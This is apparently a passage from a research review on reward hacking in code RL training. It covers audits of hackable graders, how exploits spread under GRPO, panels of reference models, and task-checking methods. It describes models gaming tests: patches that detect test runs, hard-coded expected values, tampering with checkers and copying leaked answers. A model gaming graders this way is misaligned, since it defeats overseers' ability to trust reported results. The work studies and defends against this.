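A developer could look for exploits directly by asking a model to attack the grader, but the result still depends on the model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan called a task hackable if at least one such patch passed, and the first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 14 hackable tasks. The first round of attacks found nine, and two more rounds, in which the attacker could learn from records of its failures, found another five.

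Some of the patches turned out to be correct. For the November version, Rajan read all 25 passing patches against the project's own fix and ran most of them to compare their behaviour. Seven did the same thing as the fix. Another seven were borderline, such as one that handled the empty list named in the issue but not other kinds of empty input. The remaining 11 were clearly wrong. One skipped the old behaviour only when it detected that particular tests were running, and another hard-coded the value that a test expected.

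On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were equivalent to the real fix. If those three don't count as hackable, the hackable share falls from 28.6% to 22.4% (11 of 49). If only tasks with clearly wrong passing patches count, it falls to 16% (8 of 49).

A stronger attacker raised the share from 22.4% to 57.8%. No whole number of tasks out of 49 gives 57.8%, so that figure probably leaves out a few tasks (26 of 45 would fit), but a few missing tasks can't explain so large an increase. The tests hadn't changed, so many tasks had looked safe in the first audit only because the attacker was too weak. A developer who audits tasks with a model weaker than the trainee should expect the same problem.

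The hackable share was 32.0% when Rajan withheld the project's fix from the attacker. This is closer to the situation of a model in training, which doesn't see the fix either. But the attacker had instructions to write wrong patches, while a model in training usually has instructions to solve the task. The hackable share therefore measures how many graders can be beaten, whereas g also depends on how often a model tries to beat them. The sample is also narrow, since the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

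The audit shows how much a judgement about a grader can depend on the model that tested it. It doesn't count exploit-only tasks, because every task it covers has a known fix that passes the tests.

### Whether other models benefit from the same weak tests

If other models can also exploit the weaknesses that one model finds, an audit by a single attacker could predict where other models get false passes. Rajan tested this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each with a result for every task. The June version compared their pass rates on the 14 hackable tasks with those on the other 35. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the submissions did 14.1 percentage points better on the hackable ones, and 123 of the 134 showed a gap in that direction. Rajan took the gap as evidence that weak tests had inflated the scores.

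Overly strict tests could also explain the difference between the groups. A task can be flagged as hackable only if the attacker gets a patch past its tests. Tests that reject almost everything, including correct work, will stop both the attacker and the 134 submissions. The tasks that hardly anyone can pass therefore end up in the unflagged group, so the flagged group has a higher pass rate even if every pass in it is honest. The human ratings don't correct for this, because they estimate how long a fix would take a developer, not whether the tests are fair.

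The large number of submissions also made the result look more certain than it was, because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks and so were not independent experiments. If the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easier to pass, nearly every submission would show the gap, and adding more submissions would not reveal the mistake.

In the November version, Rajan compared the flags with randomly chosen ones. Flags based on patches nobody had checked for correctness did about as well as random flags (p = 0.08), and most of the gap was associated with whether a task could be passed at all. A modest effect remained when Rajan pooled the flags, with p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.4% of the time. This is some evidence that different models benefit from the same weak tests, but it doesn't show how many of the submissions' passes were false, which would require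 checking the patches.

### False passes in published training data

A developer can inherit false passes without measuring any pass rates. Many training sets contain trajectories, full records of a model's attempts, for another model to imitate, and their makers often keep only the attempts that passed the tests. Rajan examined published trajectories selected this way from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, two collections of software tasks, and found wrong fixes among them. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a suspicious fix was wrong, so the exact number depends on whose judgement is used, as it did with the SWE-Gym false positives.

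A model trained on such trajectories learns to imitate another model's wrong patches, even if it would not have written them itself. If it then becomes the reference model for a later round of reinforcement learning, the same errors may affect its pass rates and therefore which tasks the next filter keeps.

### Panels of reference models

Using several reference models helps with sound tasks that one model happens to fail. If Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both attempted the Asynq task, the developer would have known that a good score was possible. Whether using several models also helps with exploits depends on how the developer combines their results.

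*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares several rules for choosing test questions with a panel of models. One rule keeps a question if the panel's average pass rate falls between two limits, and another keeps it if at least one model's pass rate does. The average can mislead a developer who is choosing training tasks. If two models in a panel of five always exploit a task and the other three never do, the average is 40%, which looks like useful difficulty. But each model's attempts would all receive the same reward, so none of the five would produce a group with a gradient.

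A filter that keeps a task when any one of several reference models passes it at an intermediate rate will keep more exploit-only tasks than a filter with a single model. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 20% chance of being one that exploits a given task at an intermediate rate, and otherwise never passes it. One reference model would keep the task 20% of the time. Five independent models would keep it 67% of the time, because only one of them has to find the exploit.

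Requiring all five models to pass would keep only 0.03% of such tasks, but it would also discard many sound ones. If each model has a 70% chance of being able to solve a sound task, all five can solve it only 17% of the time.

These figures assume that the five models exploit tasks independently, which is unlikely. If the models always exploited the same tasks, both rules would keep an exploit-only task 20% of the time, the same rate as with a single model. Correlation makes the lenient rule less harmful and takes away the strict rule's protection.

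*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors on multiple-choice questions were strongly correlated. On one collection with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance, but two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same developer, used the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a panel of the best available models may provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

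These figures do not carry over directly to exploits in code, where there are many ways to be wrong. A developer could measure the correlation using a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Two models each answer a question five times, and the researchers pair every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which makes 25 pairs. They set aside the pairs in which both answers are right and count how many of the rest contain the same wrong answer twice. For a filter, the developer would instead count the pairs in which both attempts passed the grader with the same exploit.

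#### A weak model and a strong one

Some developers filter on the difference between two models' results instead of combining the results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter that uses a weak and a strong Qwen model, with 16 attempts each. For science questions, where the answers and the grader were less reliable, the researchers kept only those on which the strong model's pass rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's.

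Comparing the two models' pass rates should remove many questions with wrong reference answers. If both models give the wrong reference answer 40% of the time, the difference is zero and the filter removes the question. But this works only if the strong model scores higher because of the skill the developer wants. If the weak model exploits a task 10% of the time and the strong one 70%, the difference is 60 percentage points and the task stays. Tasks with exploits that require skill, like the planted shortcuts that newer models used more often in *CheatBench*, could easily pass this filter.

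#### Using disagreement to choose tasks for inspection

A panel can also show a developer which tasks to inspect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and it didn't match the answer key. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. So when nearly all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the question was usually faulty, but such agreement was rare. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, usually without agreeing on an answer, and the key was right for most of these questions.

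*SWE-Bench Pro V2* applied a similar idea to software, running two models, each in two harnesses, on every task and investigating the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that an earlier check had missed when it compared the instructions, tests and reference fix without running anything. The method is better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too loose, because when a loose test passes a wrong solution, there is no failure to investigate. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, 23 were still hackable.

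## What a model learns from the exploitable tasks that remain

When an exploit-only task gets past the filter, only exploits can earn reward. Suppose the model exploits the task in two of eight attempts. Under GRPO, those two get a positive advantage and the other six get a negative one. If one of the six stopped and correctly reported that the task was impossible, training makes that report less likely, just as it does the ordinary failures.

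### How an exploit grows

In a simplified model of training, let p be the probability of exploiting the task instead of failing, and suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of exploiting, in whichever direction raises the average reward. The size of the update is then p(1 − p), the variance of the reward, which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, gives the square root of p(1 − p), which also peaks at p = 0.5 but changes less with p. Without the division, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 3.6 times as much training as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes as much training as raising it from 0.01 to 0.1.

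Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company planted an exploit and tracked how its use grew. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts that had to follow checkable rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned.

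Each run lasted 100 steps. "Silver" hardly ever appeared at first, but its frequency then rose to about half of all texts in roughly 20 steps. As p(1 − p) predicts, the variance of the hidden bonus within a group peaked when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word, and fell back to zero once nearly all of them did.

Exploits that were rare before training also became common. In another experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run gave a bonus for a different word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and reached 50% after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach 50%, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to be learned. The starting percentages for the rarest words are consistent with one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories,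 so the exact relationship between rarity and learning speed is uncertain for those words.

Once the exploit works nearly every time, the filter drops the task as too easy. This stops the task from reinforcing the exploit further, but it doesn't undo the changes that training on the task already made to the model's weights.

### When honest and false passes compete

On a solvable task with an exploitable grader, honest and false passes earn the same reward and therefore the same advantage. Training makes both more likely and failures less likely, but honest and false passes don't necessarily increase at the same rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for how the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers to one prompt changes, for a model that learns each prompt separately. If the answers have probabilities a and b, and p is the pass rate,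 the logarithm of a/b changes at a rate proportional to (a − b)(1 − p). The ratio therefore shifts toward the more common answer, and the change slows as p approaches 1.

Suppose the model starts with an honest pass rate (s) of 0.2 and a false-pass rate (g) of 0.1. When the total pass rate reaches 0.95, the formula gives about 0.83 for s and 0.12 for g, so the false share of passes has fallen from 33% to 13%. If the two starting rates are swapped, the false share rises from 67% to 87%. The calculation treats all honest passes as one answer and all false passes as another. Under the same formula, probability spread over many different mistakes would grow more slowly than the same probability concentrated in one exploit.

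Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general result for models that share what they learn across tasks. They define the hacked share, q, as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The log-odds of q change at a rate of p(1 − p) times the sum of two terms, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias is never negative and grows with q, because common exploits contribute more to the gradient. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. Learning to read test files could have this effect if it helps with debugging but helps even more with hard-coding. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs hack bias, the hacked share falls.

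Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% and the share of passing attempts that are hacks, q, rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all attempts that are correct drops from 40% to 36%. On an exploit-only task, q is 1 from the start, so no attempts are correct and any drop in correctness must occur on other tasks.

Moya and colleagues also prove that it's impossible to tell from the record of prompts, answers and rewards whether accepted answers are wrong without other information about correctness. A pass rate only summarizes that record, so more attempts give a more precise estimate of p but can't separate s from g. Their theory assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, so it doesn't cover overly strict tests, which were found in more than half of the tasks judged in the SWE-Gym audit.

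### What repeated filtering leaves behind

As a model improves, the sound tasks in its training set become easy and stop producing gradient. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra handled this when training a small reasoning model. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 prompts, mostly puzzles and mathematics, all with earlier pass rates of 75% or less. Between major stages, the team measured pass rates again with the current model and removed prompts that had become too easy.

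Refiltering also changes the share of flawed tasks. In the earlier example, the first filter left 514 tasks, of which 94 were exploit-only. Suppose training then raises the pass rate to 0.99 on 300 of the 397 sound tasks of medium difficulty and leaves the other 97 at 0.5. A second filter with eight attempts would keep about 121 sound tasks in total. The number of exploit-only tasks it keeps depends on how reliable the exploit has become.

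| False-pass rate after training | Exploit-only tasks kept | Share after second filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 89 | 42% |
| 0.80 | 78 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 7 | 6% |

If the model learns to exploit the flawed tasks every time, refiltering removes most of them, but by then the model has already learned the exploit. If the exploit remains unreliable, refiltering removes the sound tasks and keeps the flawed ones, whose share more than doubles from 18%. This is more likely when the model can't reuse a successful trick on other tasks, for example because each grader accepts a different mistake. Tasks with overly strict tests can also remain if the model passes them only when its answer happens to match what the tests expect.

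Even a few flawed tasks can matter once the model has mastered most of the others. Suppose 2% of the tasks are exploit-only, with a false-pass rate of 0.5, and the rest are sound. With 16 attempts per task, the number Zyphra used, the flawed tasks supply about 2% of the gradient-carrying groups when the model passes sound tasks 50% of the time. Their share rises to 12% when the pass rate on sound tasks reaches 99%, and to 56% at 99.9%.

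Washbourne and colleagues similarly report from experience that, near saturation, small verifier errors, incomplete code tests and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining gradient and stop the model from improving. They could usually trace a plateau to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible within the attempt's budget, or flaws that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. But they don't report how often each cause occurred or what share of prompts were flawed before and after refiltering.

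One stage of the ZAYA1 training used puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty. A scheduler made the puzzles harder when more than 70% of a group of attempts passed, and easier only when every attempt failed. If an exploit worked more than 70% of the time at every difficulty, the scheduler would keep making the puzzles harder even if the model solved none of them without it.

The other feature is the advantage formula, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single pass in 16 attempts gets an advantage of 15, compared with about 3.9 under standard GRPO. In the simple model of an exploit's growth, the average update is then strongest at a pass rate of about 17% instead of 50%. The formula is meant to help the model learn more from rare successes on hard problems, but it gives rare exploits the same extra weight.

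### Does moderate difficulty protect against hacking?

Prime Intellect's main finding seems to contradict the idea that tasks with intermediate pass rates are risky. The company varied the difficulty of the visible rules, kept the hidden bonus for the word "silver", and counted the steps until half of the texts contained it.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps to 50% "silver" |
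| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit grew fastest when the visible score was out of reach and slowest when the model could steadily improve it. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for a limited training signal. When texts differ in how well they follow the rules, those differences account for much of the advantage, so the bonus has less influence. When every text gets the same visible score, only the bonus distinguishes them. The company concludes that tasks of moderate difficulty can reduce reward hacking without any change to the reward.

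A difficulty filter removes both saturated and unreachable tasks, but it may not keep a model from learning exploits, because it selects tasks by their measured pass rate, which counts exploits as passes. Prime Intellect instead varied how hard it was to earn the visible score honestly. Reliable checks computed that score separately from the bonus, so "moderate difficulty" in these experiments corresponds to an intermediate honest pass rate s. An exploit-only task can have the same measured pass rate even though s = 0. Such a task resembles the condition in which every check had to pass, where the exploit took over soonest. If Prime Intellect is right, exploit-only tasks are especially risky, because they have no honest reward to compete with the exploit.

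The set-up also differs from a pass-or-fail task. A text could earn both rewards at once by following the rules and containing "silver", whereas an exploit on a coding task usually replaces the honest work. On coding tasks, honest skill might protect the model mainly by raising the pass rate until an exploit would add little reward.

The evidence for the ranking is thin. Prime Intellect gives only one number per condition. In a separate experiment, a run with no system message took 64 steps. If that run had the same set-up as the one that averaged all the checks and took 58 steps, chance alone can produce a six-step gap, nearly as large as the seven-step gap between "any one check" and "average over all checks". The difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing. Even the slowest run passed 50% within the 100 steps, so moderate difficulty delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

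Prime Intellect also added a rule against using the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation, but the model adopted the word even more readily. The company's explanation is that the rule limited the visible score, so the bonus again became the easiest way to gain reward. Repairing a task to block an exploit could backfire in the same way if the repair also makes honest work much harder.

### When false passes do harm

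The most carefully controlled experiment on whether weak graders harm a model found almost no effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a separate project from the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other half used about 100 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang preregistered the main comparison by publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data.

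After five 400-step runs with each set of tests, the models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 held-out problems. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. However, training improved both groups by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

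Some problems in the experiment were close to exploit-only. Every passing program that the untrained model wrote for them failed the stricter tests. During training, about three quarters of the groups on these problems had mixed rewards, so a pass-rate filter would tend to keep them. In those mixed groups, about 95% of the rewarded programs were false passes. Across all the problems, about 12% of the groups with at least one pass had only false passes.

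Even so, false passes stayed at about 15% of all passes throughout training. Zhang attributes this to the weak tests rewarding mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to make more. On the problem with the most persistent false passes, Zhang verified 55 programs as wrong. All 55 were different, and a search for deliberate hacking found none. Untrained models also produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang again found no growth in the share of false passes in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them Zhang's test could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

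The small average could also hide harm on particular tasks. On held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the model trained with stricter tests did 1.6 points better. In a second family of models, it did about 1.4 points worse, so the first result is at best a reason to investigate further. About half of the false passes were verified as wrong code, while the rest came from problems such as faulty extra tests or resource limits.

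*Countdown-Code* studies number puzzles in which one exploit works on every task. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper with the puzzle or its checker. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the tests, but o4-mini had tampered in about 1.2% of them.

After that fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and several other models began to exploit the puzzle within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1-8B never did, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. In another experiment with smaller models and a fixed number of examples, the models exploited the puzzle sooner when more of the examples showed tampering. As exploitation spread, honest performance got worse. Some models turned to the exploit when their honest progress stalled, while others gave up correct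 solutions for it.

The formula for a single prompt doesn't explain this well. The fine-tuned models started with exploit rates near zero, so honest solutions were presumably more common on most puzzles the models could solve at all, and training should have favored them. But the same edit to the checker works on every puzzle, while an honest solution is specific to one puzzle's numbers. Each time the edit succeeds, the model becomes more likely to try it on other puzzles.

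#### Errors that repeat across tasks

Two lines of research that Zhang summarises also suggest that repetition matters. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random during training, with new flips each time, and saw little damage when up to 15% of rewards were wrong. Egashira and colleagues added systematic false positives to arithmetic tasks, so that the grader consistently rewarded particular kinds of error. Depending on the pattern, training stalled below its best level or collapsed, and the grader's overall error rate did not predict which. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but the systematic errors that an exploit-only task produces push the model in the same direction every time.

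Li and colleagues tested how widely a grader has to accept an error before it spreads. They trained a tiny model on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. For each product, the grader accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many products shared the same wrong answer, without changing the number of errors the grader would accept.

Before training, an average of 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each product had a different wrong answer. When all 64 products had the same wrong answer, the average after training was 16.0%. Those ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and their median was below the starting level, so the average isn't evidence of reliable growth. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers clearly increased in all ten runs. The more reliable result is that widely shared errors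 persisted more than isolated ones at every learning rate at which training was stable. When each product had its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer had almost no effect.

This happens because training on one task affects the others. Training on a task makes the wrong answer more likely on all tasks if the task's grader accepts it, and less likely if the grader rejects it. Roughly, the wrong answer becomes more common overall when its pass rate is higher than the model's overall pass rate, with attempts counting for more on tasks that strongly influence each other.

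This gives opposite forecasts for the worked example, depending on where the model tries the exploit. In that example, exploit-only tasks made up 18% of the filtered set and the average pass rate was about 49%. Suppose one exploit works on all of the exploit-only tasks and no others, and that all tasks influence each other equally. If the model tries the exploit equally often on every task, only 18% of its tries succeed, which is below the average pass rate, so training discourages it. If the model tries it in 30% of attempts on exploit-only tasks but 1% of attempts elsewhere, 87% of its tries succeed, and training encourages it. The second case seems more realistic, since in tests by Gabor and colleagues, agents hard-coded answers far more often on defective problems than on sound ones.

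A model that recognises when an exploit will work is therefore more likely to learn to use it. This may also explain why the MBPP result was so mild, because the weak tests there mostly rewarded unrelated mistakes. However, training a model of about 100,000 parameters on arithmetic is very different from training coding agents, and Li and colleagues present their explanation of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis.

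### The dispute over the edge of competence

The forum essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* raises a concern that would remain even if every grader were perfect. Its author argues that developers train models on tasks that a model usually fails in one attempt but can pass in 64. Anthropic found an internal state resembling desperation that becomes active when a model keeps failing tests and is linked to reward hacking. If training consists mostly of tasks that a model usually fails, this state may be active during much of it, even in attempts that end in an honest success. Rewarding such a success could reinforce the state along with the solution, making the model more likely to hack later. The author calls these ideas speculative.

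The essay cites *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* as evidence that filtering out bad outcomes may not be enough. Researchers told a model that it could write special cases for incorrect tests, collected its solutions, and removed those that contained special cases. A model trained on the remaining honest solutions, without that instruction, still hacked more than before. This suggests that a model can learn a tendency to hack from reasoning that ends in correct work. But the instruction had encouraged the first model to consider hacking, so the experiment doesn't show that difficulty alone would have the same effect.

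The essay also gives a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on emotions. If long tasks never reward a model for reporting that it is stuck, the model learns to keep going no matter what. Even if developers include short impossible tasks that reward such a report, the model could still learn that giving up after hours of work is never rewarded. Exploit-only tasks would make this worse, because they reward an exploit but not an honest report.

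In forum discussions, some people have gone further and proposed training on easier tasks, such as those a model passes about once in four attempts. Others reply that persistence on difficult work makes recent models so useful that developers won't give it up. One reader of the essay questioned the idea of desperation, arguing that trying unusual approaches is sensible when the usual ones fail, and that the fault lies in which approaches the model is willing to try.

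Some evidence, including the experiments described earlier by Thaman and in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, suggests that difficulty encourages exploitation. False passes can also make up a larger share of the reward when genuine passes are rare, although this pattern wasn't clear in SWE-Gym.

The evidence that using easier tasks would make models less capable is weaker than either side assumes. Bae and colleagues got their best results by keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, although the essay treats it as well established that models learn most from tasks they almost always fail. The minimum pass rates of 2–3% that Barber and Denain reported reflect what practitioners usually do. A group of eight attempts is also far more likely to produce a gradient at a pass rate of 25% than at 1% or 2%.

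The capability argument is stronger over a long training run, because a model soon masters tasks that it already passes a quarter of the time. In the SWE-Gym training comparison, the cleaned set contained hard tasks that the model failed every time at first but later began to pass. Training only on easier tasks might mean leaving such tasks out until the model improved.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train copies of one model on sound tasks, each copy at a different difficulty, until all the copies reached the same ability, and then compare how often they exploit new tasks. Neither side has cited such an experiment. If the researchers chose the tasks by pass rate alone, the comparison would mix the effects of difficulty with those of grader flaws.

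## Checking tasks before their pass rates are used

A developer needs evidence beyond the pass rate to tell hard tasks from faulty ones. They can get it by reading the task and its grader side by side, running the grader on solutions that should fail, or having a person attempt the task.

A check that ignores pass rates and only removes tasks can run before or after the filter, because the same tasks survive either way. Running it afterwards takes less work, since fewer tasks remain. The order matters when one step influences the other. A reviewer who knows that a model has passed a task may take the pass as proof that a solution exists, and so approve a task that can only be passed with an exploit. A filter that runs first also discards every task with no passes, including hard tasks and tasks that an extra sentence in the prompt would fix. Repairs change pass rates too. In SWE-Gym, the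 base model passed about two more of its eight attempts on repaired tasks, so a filter that used the old pass rates would have wrongly kept or removed some of them.

### Reading the prompt against the tests

The simplest check is to have a person or a model read the prompt, the tests and the setup files and look for conflicts. Reading can reveal a requirement that the prompt leaves out, a file that the setup never creates, or an answer left where the model attempting the task can open it. This takes little effort because nothing has to run, but it gives only the reader's opinion. In one task, the grader's reference answer is 0.664815, but the formula in the prompt gives 0.664799. A reader who doesn't redo the calculation could easily miss the difference.

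In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) screened 41,349 software tasks this way. Three models judged each issue, and a task stayed only if all three thought the issue contained enough information to write the fix. This removed about a fifth of them. The researchers chose the wording of the models' instructions using 1,699 issues that human annotators had already rated. When a model with the chosen wording called an issue underspecified, the annotators agreed 83% of the time, but the model found only 10% of the issues they considered underspecified. The annotators' standard was strict, since an objection from one of three was enough. Letting any of three models reject an issue should catch more, but the paper doesn't report how many.

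One of the three judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also labelled the remaining tasks. Label A marks tasks that look cleanly solvable. B1 marks tasks whose tests fail because of unrelated code, B2 marks tasks whose tests expect names the prompt doesn't give, and B3 marks tasks whose prompts rely on outside web pages. On matched samples, with three attempts per task, GLM 4.7 solved 34% of the A tasks and 6% of the B tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% and 4%.

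Badertdinov and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the labels separate clean tasks from faulty ones. The gap does show that the B labels identify tasks that models fail, but a filter's lower limit on pass rate would remove most of those anyway. The A tasks could still be unsound, because a grader that accepts wrong work also raises the pass rate, and none of these B labels covers that fault. The researchers did no reinforcement learning on the tasks, so the effect of the labels on training is unknown.

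### RIVER

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, combined reading with a pass-rate filter in a method they called RIVER. They applied it to TMax, a collection of 14,399 synthetic tasks that a model carries out by typing commands in a terminal.

First, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each task's prompt, tests and setup file, and chose one of eight verdicts without running anything. A task was clean if a correct solution would pass and the tests really checked the answer. The other verdicts covered weak tests, tests that conflict with the prompt, missing files or services, leaked answers, ambiguous prompts, trivial tasks and other defects. GPT-5.4 found a fault in more than 60% of the tasks, and in 40.4% the main fault was weak tests. Only 10.1% and 3.3% of the tasks in two other collections were rated clean.

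Leaked answers are easy to find by reading a task's setup. In one TMax task, the model has to recover the text of a news ticker from a video, but the setup leaves the expected text in a readable file. One model first tried the task without using the file and got a similarity score of 0.37, below the 0.85 needed to pass, and then copied the file.

The TMax results suggest that reading a task can expose weak tests, which were the most common verdict. Liu and colleagues argue that it can expose only tests that demand too much. For example, one prompt specifies a C program that watches a directory for new log files, but the tests check only for a running process with the right name and for correct totals. A reader can see that these tests are weak, but not which wrong solutions would pass them.

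To check the verdicts, Yao and colleagues gave 120 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, 15 for each verdict, without showing it GPT-5.4's answers. Opus 4.8 found a fault in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled faulty, but also in 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean. Fifteen tasks are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that GPT-5.4 is much less reliable when it labels a task clean than when it labels one faulty.

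GPT-5.4 then attempted each clean task twice, and the researchers removed the tasks it failed both times. About 3,500 tasks remained, roughly a quarter of TMax and two thirds of the tasks rated clean.

This second step is also a pass-rate filter, with GPT-5.4 as the reference model. It keeps a task with pass rate p with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 51% when p is 0.3, whether or not the work that passed was correct. Among the faulty tasks that the reading missed, it therefore tends to remove those whose tests reject correct work and keep those whose tests accept wrong work.

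#### Training results

An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 19.4 points on four terminal benchmarks after training with RIVER, 17.7 after training on 3,500 random TMax tasks instead, and 12.5 before reinforcement learning. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.2 for the RIVER model and 0.7 for the random-task model. The paper reports a similar spread for the model before reinforcement learning, so the seeds seem to be repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. If so, a second training run could change the 1.7-point gap considerably.

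Yao and colleagues also trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the 3,500 tasks. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than when training on all of TMax. The researchers took the scores for training on all of TMax from its developers' report, and some details of the training set-up differed.

The results don't show which step helped, because no run used only the reading or only the GPT-5.4 filter. A small model will rarely pass a task that GPT-5.4 fails twice, so removing those tasks should increase the share of groups that produce a gradient even if the reading had no effect. The 8-billion-parameter model's training also included a penalty for repeating commands, which raised its scores in a separate comparison. If the run on random tasks lacked that penalty, part of the 1.7-point gain comes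 from the penalty. Training on equal numbers of tasks chosen by each step alone would separate the effects of the two steps.

### Attempts that should fail

The usual check is that a grader rejects the untouched starting state and accepts the reference solution. It takes two runs of the grader and no model. Liu and colleagues applied it to 21,099 software tasks from three collections, and 17,861 passed. The most common defect, found in 1,652 tasks, was a reference fix that didn't pass its own tests. Another 391 tasks had no usable tests, in some cases because the tests already passed on the old code.

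Checking tasks mostly takes computing time. Badertdinov and colleagues used about 26,400 machine-hours to build 583,809 candidate tasks, an average of 2.7 minutes each. They also ran the tests three times on the tasks that had passed the other steps, and dropped the 3% whose results changed between runs.

Testing a grader with an attempt that does nothing won't catch a grader that requires some change but accepts almost any. One task from Pillow, an image library, is to make a function for inverting images flip every pixel of a black-and-white image instead of crashing. The only test that affects the grade calls the function but doesn't check the result. An attempt that does nothing fails because the function still crashes, but one that makes the function return the image unchanged passes.

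A stricter version gives a model the files and tools but not the prompt. If the model passes, it has earned the reward without knowing the request, perhaps because the answer is in the files. A pass is only a reason to inspect the task, since a model exploring a code repository might find the bug and fix it honestly. A failure proves little, because the model may not know where to put its answer. Each attempt uses about as much compute as an ordinary one. Neither RIVER nor the checks by Liu and colleagues include this kind of attempt, so they don't show how many faults it would find.

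*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide by a Terminal-Bench reviewer, suggests adding information instead of removing it. The reviewer puts the tests' names and signatures in the prompt and sees whether models do better than expected. A large improvement could mean that the original prompt omits something the tests require, or that the tests are easy to game with the added information.

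### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

The next check looks for a specific wrong solution that the grader accepts. Liu and colleagues gave an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B the issue, the reference fix, the tests and a working copy of the project. The agent wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the reference fix, and ran them through the same scorer that training would use. The tests were too loose if a wrong patch passed and too strict if a correct one failed.

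In one task, the issue is a request to rename the class EnumMeta to EnumType in amaranth, a hardware design library. Instead of renaming the class, the agent added one line that made the new name point to the old class, and all 20 tests passed. In another task, a program's help text omits an option. The agent added the option to the printed text, but the patch failed because the test requires the function to return the text instead of printing it.

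The agent answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reference fix solves the issue, whether the tests check what the issue asks for, and whether the issue mentions everything the tests require. If the third question came before the second, the agent would treat every overly strict test as a gap in the prompt and fill that gap by telling the model to copy the reference fix's design.

| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
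| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks checked | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Tests too loose | 28% | 22% | 36% | 30% |
| Tests too strict | 8% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Accepted | 59% | 33% | 40% | 42% |

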